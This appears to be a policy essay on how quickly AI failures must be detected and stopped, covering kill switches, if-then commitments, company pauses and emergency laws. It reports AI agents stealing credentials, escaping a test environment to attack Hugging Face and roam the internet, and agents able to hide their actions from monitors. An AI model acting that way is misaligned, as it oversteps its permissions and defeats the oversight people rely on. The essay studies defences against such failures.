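A simple calculation shows when it is worth having. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *q* the chance that people would respond too late to a real one, *H* the harm if they do, and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. If people would recognise every false alarm and the automatic stop always works, the trigger is better on average when

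*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose that one alarm in 100 is real and people would be too late half the time. An automatic stop is then worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is at least about 200 times the cost of an unnecessary stop. If stopping a test run wastes $50,000 of computing, the failure would have to cost more than about $10 million. If cutting off a country's networks costs $10 billion, the failure would have to cost more than about $2 trillion. If a better monitor made one alarm in ten real, the harm would need to be only 18 times the cost of an unnecessary stop. These numbers are invented for illustration. A shorter B raises *q*, which makes the automatic stop more attractive, but in this example it can at most halve the required harm. A more reliable alarm can reduce it further.

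The calculation leaves out people or AI systems that set off the trigger on purpose. If a hospital's software shuts down at any sign of an intrusion, an attacker can shut it down by faking one. Triggers can also set each other off, for example when one company's shutdown looks like an attack to its customers' systems. After many false alarms, people tend to raise the threshold or switch the trigger off.

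The danger is greatest when the automatic response is an attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The satellites had detected sunlight on high clouds. An automatic launch would have left him no time to judge. Schelling also described how fear of a surprise attack can feed on itself, since each side has more reason to strike early if it thinks the other might. States that automated the sabotage of each other's AI projects would have the same problem. An automatic trigger is therefore much safer when it stops its owner's system than when it acts against someone else's.

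OpenAI has adopted something between an automatic trigger and a fresh decision. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a monitor that alerts the company's safety, security and research teams when an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A doubtful alarm therefore stops the work, whereas in most organisations the work would continue. On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation runs five and a half hours after the alert. If the rule had been in force and they had followed it, they would have stopped the runs five hours earlier.

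The rule requires extra computing power, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored. The rule also depends on the monitor working. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that agents could have used a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

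### If-then commitments

The best-known promises by AI companies are *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays releasing the model or developing it further.

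Karnofsky calls the capability a *tripwire*. In his main example, a model crosses it when it could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. The company may then offer the model to the public only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal the weights. A company that can't meet these conditions should not keep the model.

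Testing the tripwire directly by asking volunteers to build a weapon would be too dangerous, so evaluators use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. They reason that a model that fails these would also fail at the real task. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the capability is near.

An if-then commitment takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability, not when a failure is detected. It is a promise to refrain from steps that could lead to the failure. The company therefore has to act within the precursor gap described earlier, which could last months even if breakout time would be minutes. This is the main reason such a commitment could still be useful when breakout time is very short. The advantage disappears if the dangerous capability arrives together with its precursor.

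Karnofsky also sees a political advantage, because people can agree on the commitment without agreeing on a forecast. Those who think the danger is imminent expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote expect it to require little more than some tests. Companies can also work back from the tripwire to decide when each safeguard has to be ready, and regulators can later adopt whatever proves practical.

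Critics doubt that companies would stop when test results showed they should. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, a reply to the treaty proposal, asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests imagining which tripwires a careful person would have chosen in 2020, one of which might have been an AI system that appears to deceive people or pretends to share their aims. The essay argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, and that companies should therefore pause. Some of those imagined tripwires may have been poor, since a model can deceive someone in a laboratory test without being able to do much damage. But the essay identifies a real weakness, because a company that chooses its own tripwire can always find reasons to move it as its models get closer.

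By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed commitments of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have some by early 2025. Google DeepMind left itself the most room. If a model reached a threshold too early, it would pause further work "or implement additional protocols", which could mean more precise tests.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implicitly required the company to temporarily stop training stronger models if it was scaling them up faster than it could put "the necessary safety procedures" into practice.

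Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, after 29 months. It told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The replacement, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on safety roadmaps, published risk reports and outside reviews. Anthropic thus moved from promising to refrain towards promising to prepare and to inform the public. It had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to the policy's page on Anthropic's website.

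This is close to what Kydland and Prescott would predict. Their theory does not count a reaction to new circumstances as breaking a commitment, but competition between AI companies was not new in 2026, since OpenAI and Google were already racing each other when Anthropic made the pledge. The lack of regulation is a better excuse, because in 2023 a company could reasonably have hoped that governments would soon impose the same limits on everyone.

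In a podcast interview with Nils Gilman, reported by Gardels, Stuart Russell says that investors would dismiss a chief executive who refused to release another system until someone had solved the problem of control. According to Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else agreed to stop too.

The removal also made other companies' promises less believable. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless.

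The pledge had effects while it lasted, so that last view goes too far. Anthropic said it had to hire many more people in security and other safety teams to be ready for the next threshold, so a promise to refrain led to preparation. Policies like this one also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But a pledge that its author can withdraw is least dependable when it becomes hard to keep, which is when people would most need it.

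### Did OpenAI have to pause?

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, so its actions can be compared with its earlier promises. It made those promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where the highest danger level is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

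| What OpenAI did | When | Prior promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | from 7 August | partly covered by the framework |
| Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release | two weeks, announced 18 August | none that clearly required it |
| Kept its largest planned training run on hold | until 28 August | arguable |
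| Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | none that clearly required it |
| Withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra | September | the framework bars release without sufficient safeguards |

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security rules.

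Whether this kept the promise depends on how one reads it. A strict reader could say that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified stricter controls for the work that continued. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared Astra Critical and said that the safeguards were sufficient. A promise to halt until safeguards are "specified" is easy to satisfy, because the company decides when it has specified enough.

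OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. A rewrite is reasonable when the old rules were written when models were much weaker. But if the company changes a rule just as it begins to apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is improving the rule or avoiding it.

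The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. It did not cite this clause for its decisions on Astra.

The attack on Hugging Face was a second cause of the two-week pause, and here the framework required much less. If OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework commits it to a review but does not mention a pause. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The 30-minute rule from August covers the activity that raised the alarm, whereas OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models generally.

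During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them break out and reach the internet, and that the company fixed these flaws before it resumed training. OpenAI had not clearly promised to do this useful work, so a company may stop without a binding commitment. But the two training pauses were short and OpenAI alone decided when they ended, so they are weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a year-long pause while its rivals kept going.

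OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). This is the clearest case in the table of a company keeping its promise, although OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

The framework probably sped up the August decision. OpenAI already had a definition of the dangerous level, tests for it, and a group of senior staff to advise on the results. After a few days of testing, it moved to a partial pause overnight. Without the framework, it might have spent those days arguing about what counted as dangerous.

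### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

A promise is harder to break quietly if someone outside the company can watch. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match that. Both companies thus promised the measure that would set them back least against competitors, which fits Russell's account of why they will not slow down alone.

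Embedded evaluators could still make it easier to believe a company's promise to respond, since they could see whether engineers had stopped a run within 30 minutes. METR and Redwood's findings at OpenAI show that outsiders with access can find weaknesses in a company's monitoring. If the breakout time is an hour, though, an evaluator who can only report afterwards is too slow. She would need the authority to stop the run herself, which a pledge to admit evaluators doesn't by itself give her.

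On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

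The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. The White House's statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), gives these dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways.
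- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These are promises to prepare, and some are specific enough that outsiders could check them on the day. None requires a company to stop training or shut anything down within a given time. The wording about the board committee is also weak, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and then not hold it.

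The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit provision a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but her question is fair. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and the accord has no penalties to counter that incentive.

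### Which promises keep their value

The value of a promise depends on when it falls due and on how much time is left at that moment.

| Breakout time | Promise to refrain | Promise to prepare | Promise to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | can still prevent the failure | helps only by speeding up detection or delaying the point of no return | worthless |
| Minutes to hours | can still prevent the failure | essential, because nobody can build an off switch in time | useful if the stop is automatic or staff have standing orders |
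| Days to weeks | can still prevent the failure | very useful | useful if people have settled the decision and don't reopen it |
| Months to years | can still prevent the failure, but rivals have time to put pressure on whoever keeps it | useful, though some preparation can wait until after detection | easier to enforce, but less necessary |

A promise to refrain is useful however short the breakout time, because it applies before the failure begins. It is also the hardest promise to keep, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company will not keep it indefinitely if its rivals have made no such promise. Where B would be negative, the promise therefore needs an authority that can impose the same limit on every company.

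Promises to prepare cost less than promises to respond and are easier to check. They matter most when the breakout time B is short but positive. An off switch is useful even if the company installed it reluctantly, as long as someone is willing to press it. Preparation can also make a promise to respond more believable, because a company that has practised a shutdown and knows its cost has fewer reasons to hesitate.

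When B is very short, the sceptic is right about promises to respond if a senior manager still has to approve the response. The same promise can work if engineers have the authority to act and treat a doubtful alarm as a reason to stop. When B is several years, people lose less by not having a promise, because they have time to weigh the evidence and decide what to do, but they also have time to abandon a promise they have made. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted two years and five months, so it would have ended before a failure that took three years became irreversible.

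## What rules fit short and long breakout times

Responders can contain a failure only if their response time (R) is shorter than the breakout time (B), which is the total time before the failure becomes irreversible (T) minus the time taken to detect it (D). A rule can therefore help by speeding up detection or response, slowing the failure down, or preventing it.

In the invented cloud example with a T of 15 days, the companies finished four days too late. They could have made up those days by noticing the traffic on day 5 instead of day 9, by responding in 6 days instead of 10, or by slowing the copying so that it took 19 days to become irreversible. These remedies can replace each other only when T is fairly long. If the copies became irremovable after an hour, even an instant alarm would not help a company whose managers need a day to decide.

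### Four ways to meet the deadline

Companies can detect failures earlier, without waiting for a law, by monitoring their agents in real time. The monitoring mainly requires extra computing power, about a fifth of what the monitored activity uses in OpenAI's case. Outside auditors can look for problems that a company's own staff miss. California has passed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and set up independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

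CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. They also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. A METR employee had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

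The US government also has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which IFP recommends funding with at least $84 million a year. The research group EleutherAI suggests a cheaper measure, which is to run new audits on old models and estimate how much misbehaviour the original audits missed. This would give regulators some idea of how many failures nobody has noticed.

To respond faster, a company needs a working off switch, staff with authority to use it, and practice. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but it may not hold for an agent that has stolen other credentials, as OpenAI's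 agents did in July. Companies also need a way to reach each other. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system could lose hours or days finding the right people and persuading them to shut it down. A shared list of emergency contacts could shorten that delay and would cost almost nothing.

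Slowing a failure means limiting how much an AI system can do in a given time. A developer can cap the number of decisions an agent makes per minute, and a cloud company can limit how quickly a new customer adds servers. If such a limit made an escaped system double once a day instead of once an hour, the system would take 24 times as long to reach any given number of copies. These limits also make legitimate customers wait.

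Chips could also be designed to stop an escaped AI system without human action. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license". If the license lasted a week, a system that had escaped onto such chips would stop within a week unless somebody renewed the license. But chips already in use do not have this feature, and replacing most of them would take years.

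Only prevention works when B is negative. Developers can already keep dangerous tests on computers with no route to the internet, though OpenAI believed it had done so before the attack on Hugging Face. Governments can require permission for a dangerous activity or forbid it, as international compute limits would. The California experts propose letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A cap would also delay useful research by companies whose systems would have been safe.

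IFP's narrower version would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute into safety research or into products that use existing models. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Nobody has set these thresholds yet, and IFP wants careful analysis first.

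### Circuit breakers and staged measures

Gruetzemacher proposes different emergency measures for accidental and adversarial losses of control. For accidents, he recommends installing circuit breakers in advance. These automatically cut the links between systems, and operators can quickly reset them.

An adversarial AI system would still be a threat after the links were broken. Gruetzemacher recommends staged measures for that case, borrowed from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy. Officials might first isolate one system, then cut off networks, and finally shut down power stations. Each harsher step needs approval from a more senior authority and stays in force until someone verifies that the system is no longer a threat.

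Trading halts are a clear example of a circuit breaker. American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, they close for the day. In March 2020 the 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in ten days. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes, although nobody had established that the market was safe.

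Reactors stop in much the same way but restart differently. When a safety reading goes out of range, control rods enter the core within seconds. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power failure also makes them drop. Gruetzemacher wants the same default for AI, so that a broken circuit breaker leaves the system disconnected. Reactors typically need out-of-range readings from two independent sensors before they shut down, which prevents many false alarms. After a shutdown, operators have to find the cause before they restart the reactor.

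AI developers would do better to copy the reactor than the market. A market can safely resume after 15 minutes because the pause gives traders time to think, but an agent that was breaking into a network will probably continue from where it stopped. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, which would combine an automatic stop with a deliberate restart.

Shutting down a reactor doesn't remove all the danger, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. Stopping an AI agent likewise doesn't cancel the passwords it has stolen or remove the software it has published, so an emergency plan has to cover those as well.

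Gruetzemacher's scheme requires responders to know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but he acknowledges that he doesn't explain how they would tell. RAND's players couldn't tell whether they faced an AI system or China. The safest course is probably to stop the system automatically and treat it as an adversary until somebody has checked. This would be reasonable for one company's agents, but Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for measures as harmful as cutting off power to a country, because a false alarm could itself be a disaster. His exception is a trigger with an extreme threshold, for when people can no longer carry out a shutdown themselves.

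### Who can order a model to stop

The United States government has already halted two models within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably used an export control procedure that lets it impose a licence requirement by letter, without the usual public consultation.

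The order came quickly, but the evidence for it was disputed. The government believed that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter contained no details, and that the method for getting around the safeguards had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

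It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Export controls have not usually covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some of these uses. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these laws unprecedented. Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts, so no court ruled on the order. Another company might sue, and a judge might suspend the order.

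The order would also work poorly against a failure inside a company. It restricted foreigners' access, so American employees could presumably have kept running the models on Anthropic's own computers. Rozenshtein points out that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later came from an internal test, so blocking foreign customers would not have stopped them.

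Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated concern.

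The European Commission normally has to give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this step in an urgent case. An ordinary recall would therefore take weeks, while an urgent one could legally take days if the Commission already had the evaluation. The recall power covers models on the European market, so it might not apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

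California has no power to shut down a model immediately, but the November recommendations would create one. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. This table compares the two proposals, based on Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California recommendations |
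|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | the secretary of homeland security | state officials |
| What justifies it | for example, an AI system sabotages its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| What officials can order | anything from limited access to full shutdown, in proportion to the danger | the least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
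| How a company can object | ask for reconsideration within 48 hours while the order stays in force, then go to a federal appeals court | ask a court to suspend the order, which takes effect at once |

Under both proposals, officials could act within days because the order would come before any court review. But neither was law by late November 2026, and someone would still have to recognise the emergency. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) warns that it is unclear who would use these switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

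The attack on Hugging Face, which helped inspire the federal bill, might not have triggered the bill's emergency provisions, because they generally cover behaviour outside structured tests and the agents escaped from such a test. Lieu's office argues in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that the agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. An off switch would not have shortened that delay, which was in detection (D) rather than R. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know what they were doing, and a government with a switch would not have known either.

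### When an automatic stop is worth the false alarms

Suppose one alarm in 200 is real. A needless shutdown costs 1 unit, which might be a day's revenue, and a missed failure costs *L*. These numbers are invented.

For every 200 alarms, ignoring them all costs *L*, because one real failure gets through. Stopping automatically at every alarm costs 199 units for the false ones. If the stop always prevents the real failure, stopping automatically is cheaper than doing nothing when

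*L* > 199.

With more time, people can check each alarm before they shut anything down. If a check clears 90 percent of the false alarms and never clears a real one, 19.9 needless shutdowns remain in every 200 alarms. If the check always finishes in time, checking is worthwhile once *L* exceeds about 20, and stopping automatically is never better than checking.

But a real failure might become irreversible during the check. If the chance of that is *s*, checking first costs 19.9 + *sL*. An automatic stop is then cheaper when 199 < 19.9 + *sL*, or

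*L* > 179.1/*s*.

| Chance that the check takes too long (*s*) | Ignore the alarms | Check first | Stop automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *L* below 20 | *L* above 20 | never |
| 1 percent | *L* below 20 | *L* from 20 to 17,910 | *L* above 17,910 |
| 10 percent | *L* below 22 | *L* from 22 to 1,791 | *L* above 1,791 |
| 50 percent | *L* below 40 | *L* from 40 to 358 | *L* above 358 |
| 90 percent or more | *L* below 199 | never | *L* above 199 |

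A longer breakout time makes *s* smaller, so it takes a much worse failure to justify stopping without a check. If people have weeks, *s* is close to zero and they should nearly always check first. If they have minutes, checking is pointless, and the decision depends only on whether *L* is above 199.

Pausing the system during the check can be better than either shutting it down at once or letting it run. Suppose each pause causes a loss of 0.05 units. Two hundred pauses lose 10 units and the remaining needless shutdowns lose 19.9, for a total of 29.9, and no real failure gets through. This total is much smaller than the loss from 199 needless shutdowns. It is also smaller than the loss from letting the system run during the check if *sL* is more than 10. When *s* is 10 percent, this is true of any failure that causes a loss of more than 100 units. OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets the activity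 continue while staff check the alarm. A company that could pause with little loss would do better to pause first.

The pause works only if it stops the failure, and pausing agents in a company's own data centre does not stop copies running elsewhere. The share of alarms that are real is also hard to know for a kind of failure that has never happened. If only one in 2,000 alarms were real, the threshold for an automatic stop would rise from 199 to 1,999.

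### Acting too early or too late

The calculation assumes that regulators already know what an alarm looks like. They know less when they are deciding whether a new technology needs rules at all. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

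After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom commissioned a report that applied similar reasoning to AI. The report, published in June 2025, warned that the opportunity to set effective rules might not last indefinitely and that the harm from inaction could be "extremely high", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

Both mistakes may have happened in June 2026. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two commercial models on evidence that Anthropic disputed. Two weeks later, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert about the agents that would go on to attack Hugging Face, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. If Anthropic's account is right, the Commerce Department acted on weaker evidence than OpenAI's staff had.

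Waiting longer may not make the evidence much clearer. EleutherAI simulated how AI systems that resist oversight could spread as AI takes over more of the work of building AI. On the typical failing path, these "uncooperative" systems do a fifth of this work about 1.4 years after AI has doubled the pace of development. On the fastest paths, they reach that share in about five months. Observable misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but every simulated path that ends well looks almost the same as one that ends badly. A regulator could therefore have a year of data and still not know which path it was on. EleutherAI presents the simulation as a proof of concept, and many of its inputs are rough estimates.

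One answer to the dilemma is to take small, reversible steps on weak evidence and keep drastic ones for strong evidence. A regulator that suspected a model of concealing its actions could order an extra audit and restrict the model's permissions, then lift the restrictions if the audit found nothing. A ban could expire after 90 days unless officials made a new case for it.

But escalating step by step takes time. Suppose a failure has a breakout time of 10 days, and officials try three increasingly severe measures that take 4 days each. If only the last one works, they finish on day 12, two days too late. When the breakout time is short, officials may not have time to escalate, and they are back to choosing between a drastic measure that may be unnecessary and a mild one that may fail.

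### Objections to strong emergency powers

EleutherAI notes that the ability to halt AI development completely would give a regulator a huge amount of power. Licensed chips would have the same drawback, since whoever issued the licences could switch off the chips of a rival or critic. EleutherAI prefers a reliable early warning system, because anyone could act on its information without central control. This would be less open to abuse, but it relies on companies stopping voluntarily, and Russell's account of the industry suggests that they won't do so alone.

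A related worry is that governments will declare emergencies for other reasons, and the June order is the best evidence for it. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and had barred it from Pentagon work. The administration reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with comparable cyber skills, and the secretary of defense publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that the order could be an overreaction or part of a vendetta, and concludes that Congress should set standards and a defined process. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) also describes a lack of consistent rules.

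The same case is a reason to pass an emergency law. If the June order was an abuse, the government committed it under an export law that did not require it to publish its evidence. A law with stated triggers, court review and an expiry date would give companies a basis for challenging such orders. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process "grounded in technical facts". But officials would probably use a clear power more often than a doubtful one, so even a well-written law could lead to more needless shutdowns.

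Shutdowns also harm people other than the developer. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend computer systems, although it was meant to stop attackers. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the security executive Darren Guccione says that smaller companies would suffer most because they are more likely to depend on a single model. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this problem, since it could require developers to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which would make a shutdown much less disruptive if the backup works.

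Some critics doubt the switches would work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. For a failure with a breakout time of an hour, he is surely right. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and then stop improving. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring timed drills and publishing the results, which would give companies a reason to beat the minimum.

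Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues in ITPro's article that AI runs on phones, laptops and many separate networks, and responders would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This is a strong objection to relying on an off switch for models that anyone can download, but a weaker one for the most capable models of Anthropic and OpenAI, which normally run on computers the companies own or rent.

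### Resilience instead

Some critics would rather prepare society to withstand AI failures than give governments the power to stop them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for RAND, makes this case. Jackson borrows the term "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems with complicated connections and little slack. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common, because companies are adding these agents to systems that are already complicated.

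He argues that countries and companies should compare the benefits of AI after subtracting the damage. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from advanced AI but loses 40 to accidents, for a net gain of 60. A second country starts two years later with the same yearly gains but is better prepared and loses only 20, for a net gain of 80. Eight years after the first country started, their total net gains are equal, and from then on the second is ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show why caution might not be a handicap in the long run.

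Resilient infrastructure, such as a power grid that engineers can run by hand, lengthens T. Resilience also reduces the harm from shutdowns. If hospitals could work on paper for a week, a needless shutdown might do 0.2 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold for an automatic stop in the example would fall from 199 to about 40. Finally, resilience limits the damage when detection comes too late for any response.

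Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI down, but his own evidence is discouraging. He writes that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a catastrophe that destroys infrastructure. Preparation costs money every year and wins few votes in years when nothing goes wrong.

Resilience also has limits, and Jackson is mainly concerned with accidents that a country can survive. Stored food and paper records would keep people alive during a shutdown, but they would not by themselves restore control over a system that people could no longer stop. Resilience can therefore replace emergency powers for ordinary accidents, but for the worst failures it mainly makes those powers less harmful to use. Companies might also take larger risks if they expected everyone else to absorb the damage.

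### Matching the rules to the time available

| Breakout time | Rules that can work | Rules that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | limits on permissions, approval before dangerous training or tests, resilience | every kind of response |
| Hours | automatic stops, engineers with authority to shut a system down | orders from a government, unless officials prepared them in advance |
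| Weeks | existing emergency powers, practised shutdown plans, incident reports within a day or two | new laws, reports that companies can delay for 15 days |
| Months | special audits, staged restrictions, narrow emergency laws | most treaties and ordinary legislation |
| Years | licensing, ordinary laws, keeping people trained to replace an AI system | little, unless governments keep postponing the decision |

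Regulators will rarely know which row they are in. They can still start with rules that don't depend on the answer. IFP uses a similar test, favouring measures that cost little or have other benefits even if AI research never speeds up dangerously. Five kinds of rule pass it fairly well:

- Developers should have an off switch and prove in regular drills that it works. It is just as useful against an ordinary software fault.
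- AI agents should have only the permissions their task requires, which also limits what a hacker can do with a hijacked agent.
- Developers should keep records that an outside investigator can follow without their help.
- Governments need technical staff who can judge an alarm. Without them, officials have to rely on the developer or on whoever complained about it.
- Hospitals, utilities and other essential services should be able to run for a while without AI, as they might have to in any long network failure.

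Companies can begin on most of these now. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* recommends that they write down how to disable each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else will stop working. This would take a few days of staff time per system, and a company that needs ten hours to shut something down would find that out before an emergency. Somani and colleagues also want developers to prepare containment measures in advance, because these may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

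Other rules are justified only for some breakout times. An automatic shutdown of every data centre in a country would be reckless if officials had weeks to check the alarm. A licensing system that takes three years to set up is sensible for a slow failure but provides no protection from a fast one during those three years.

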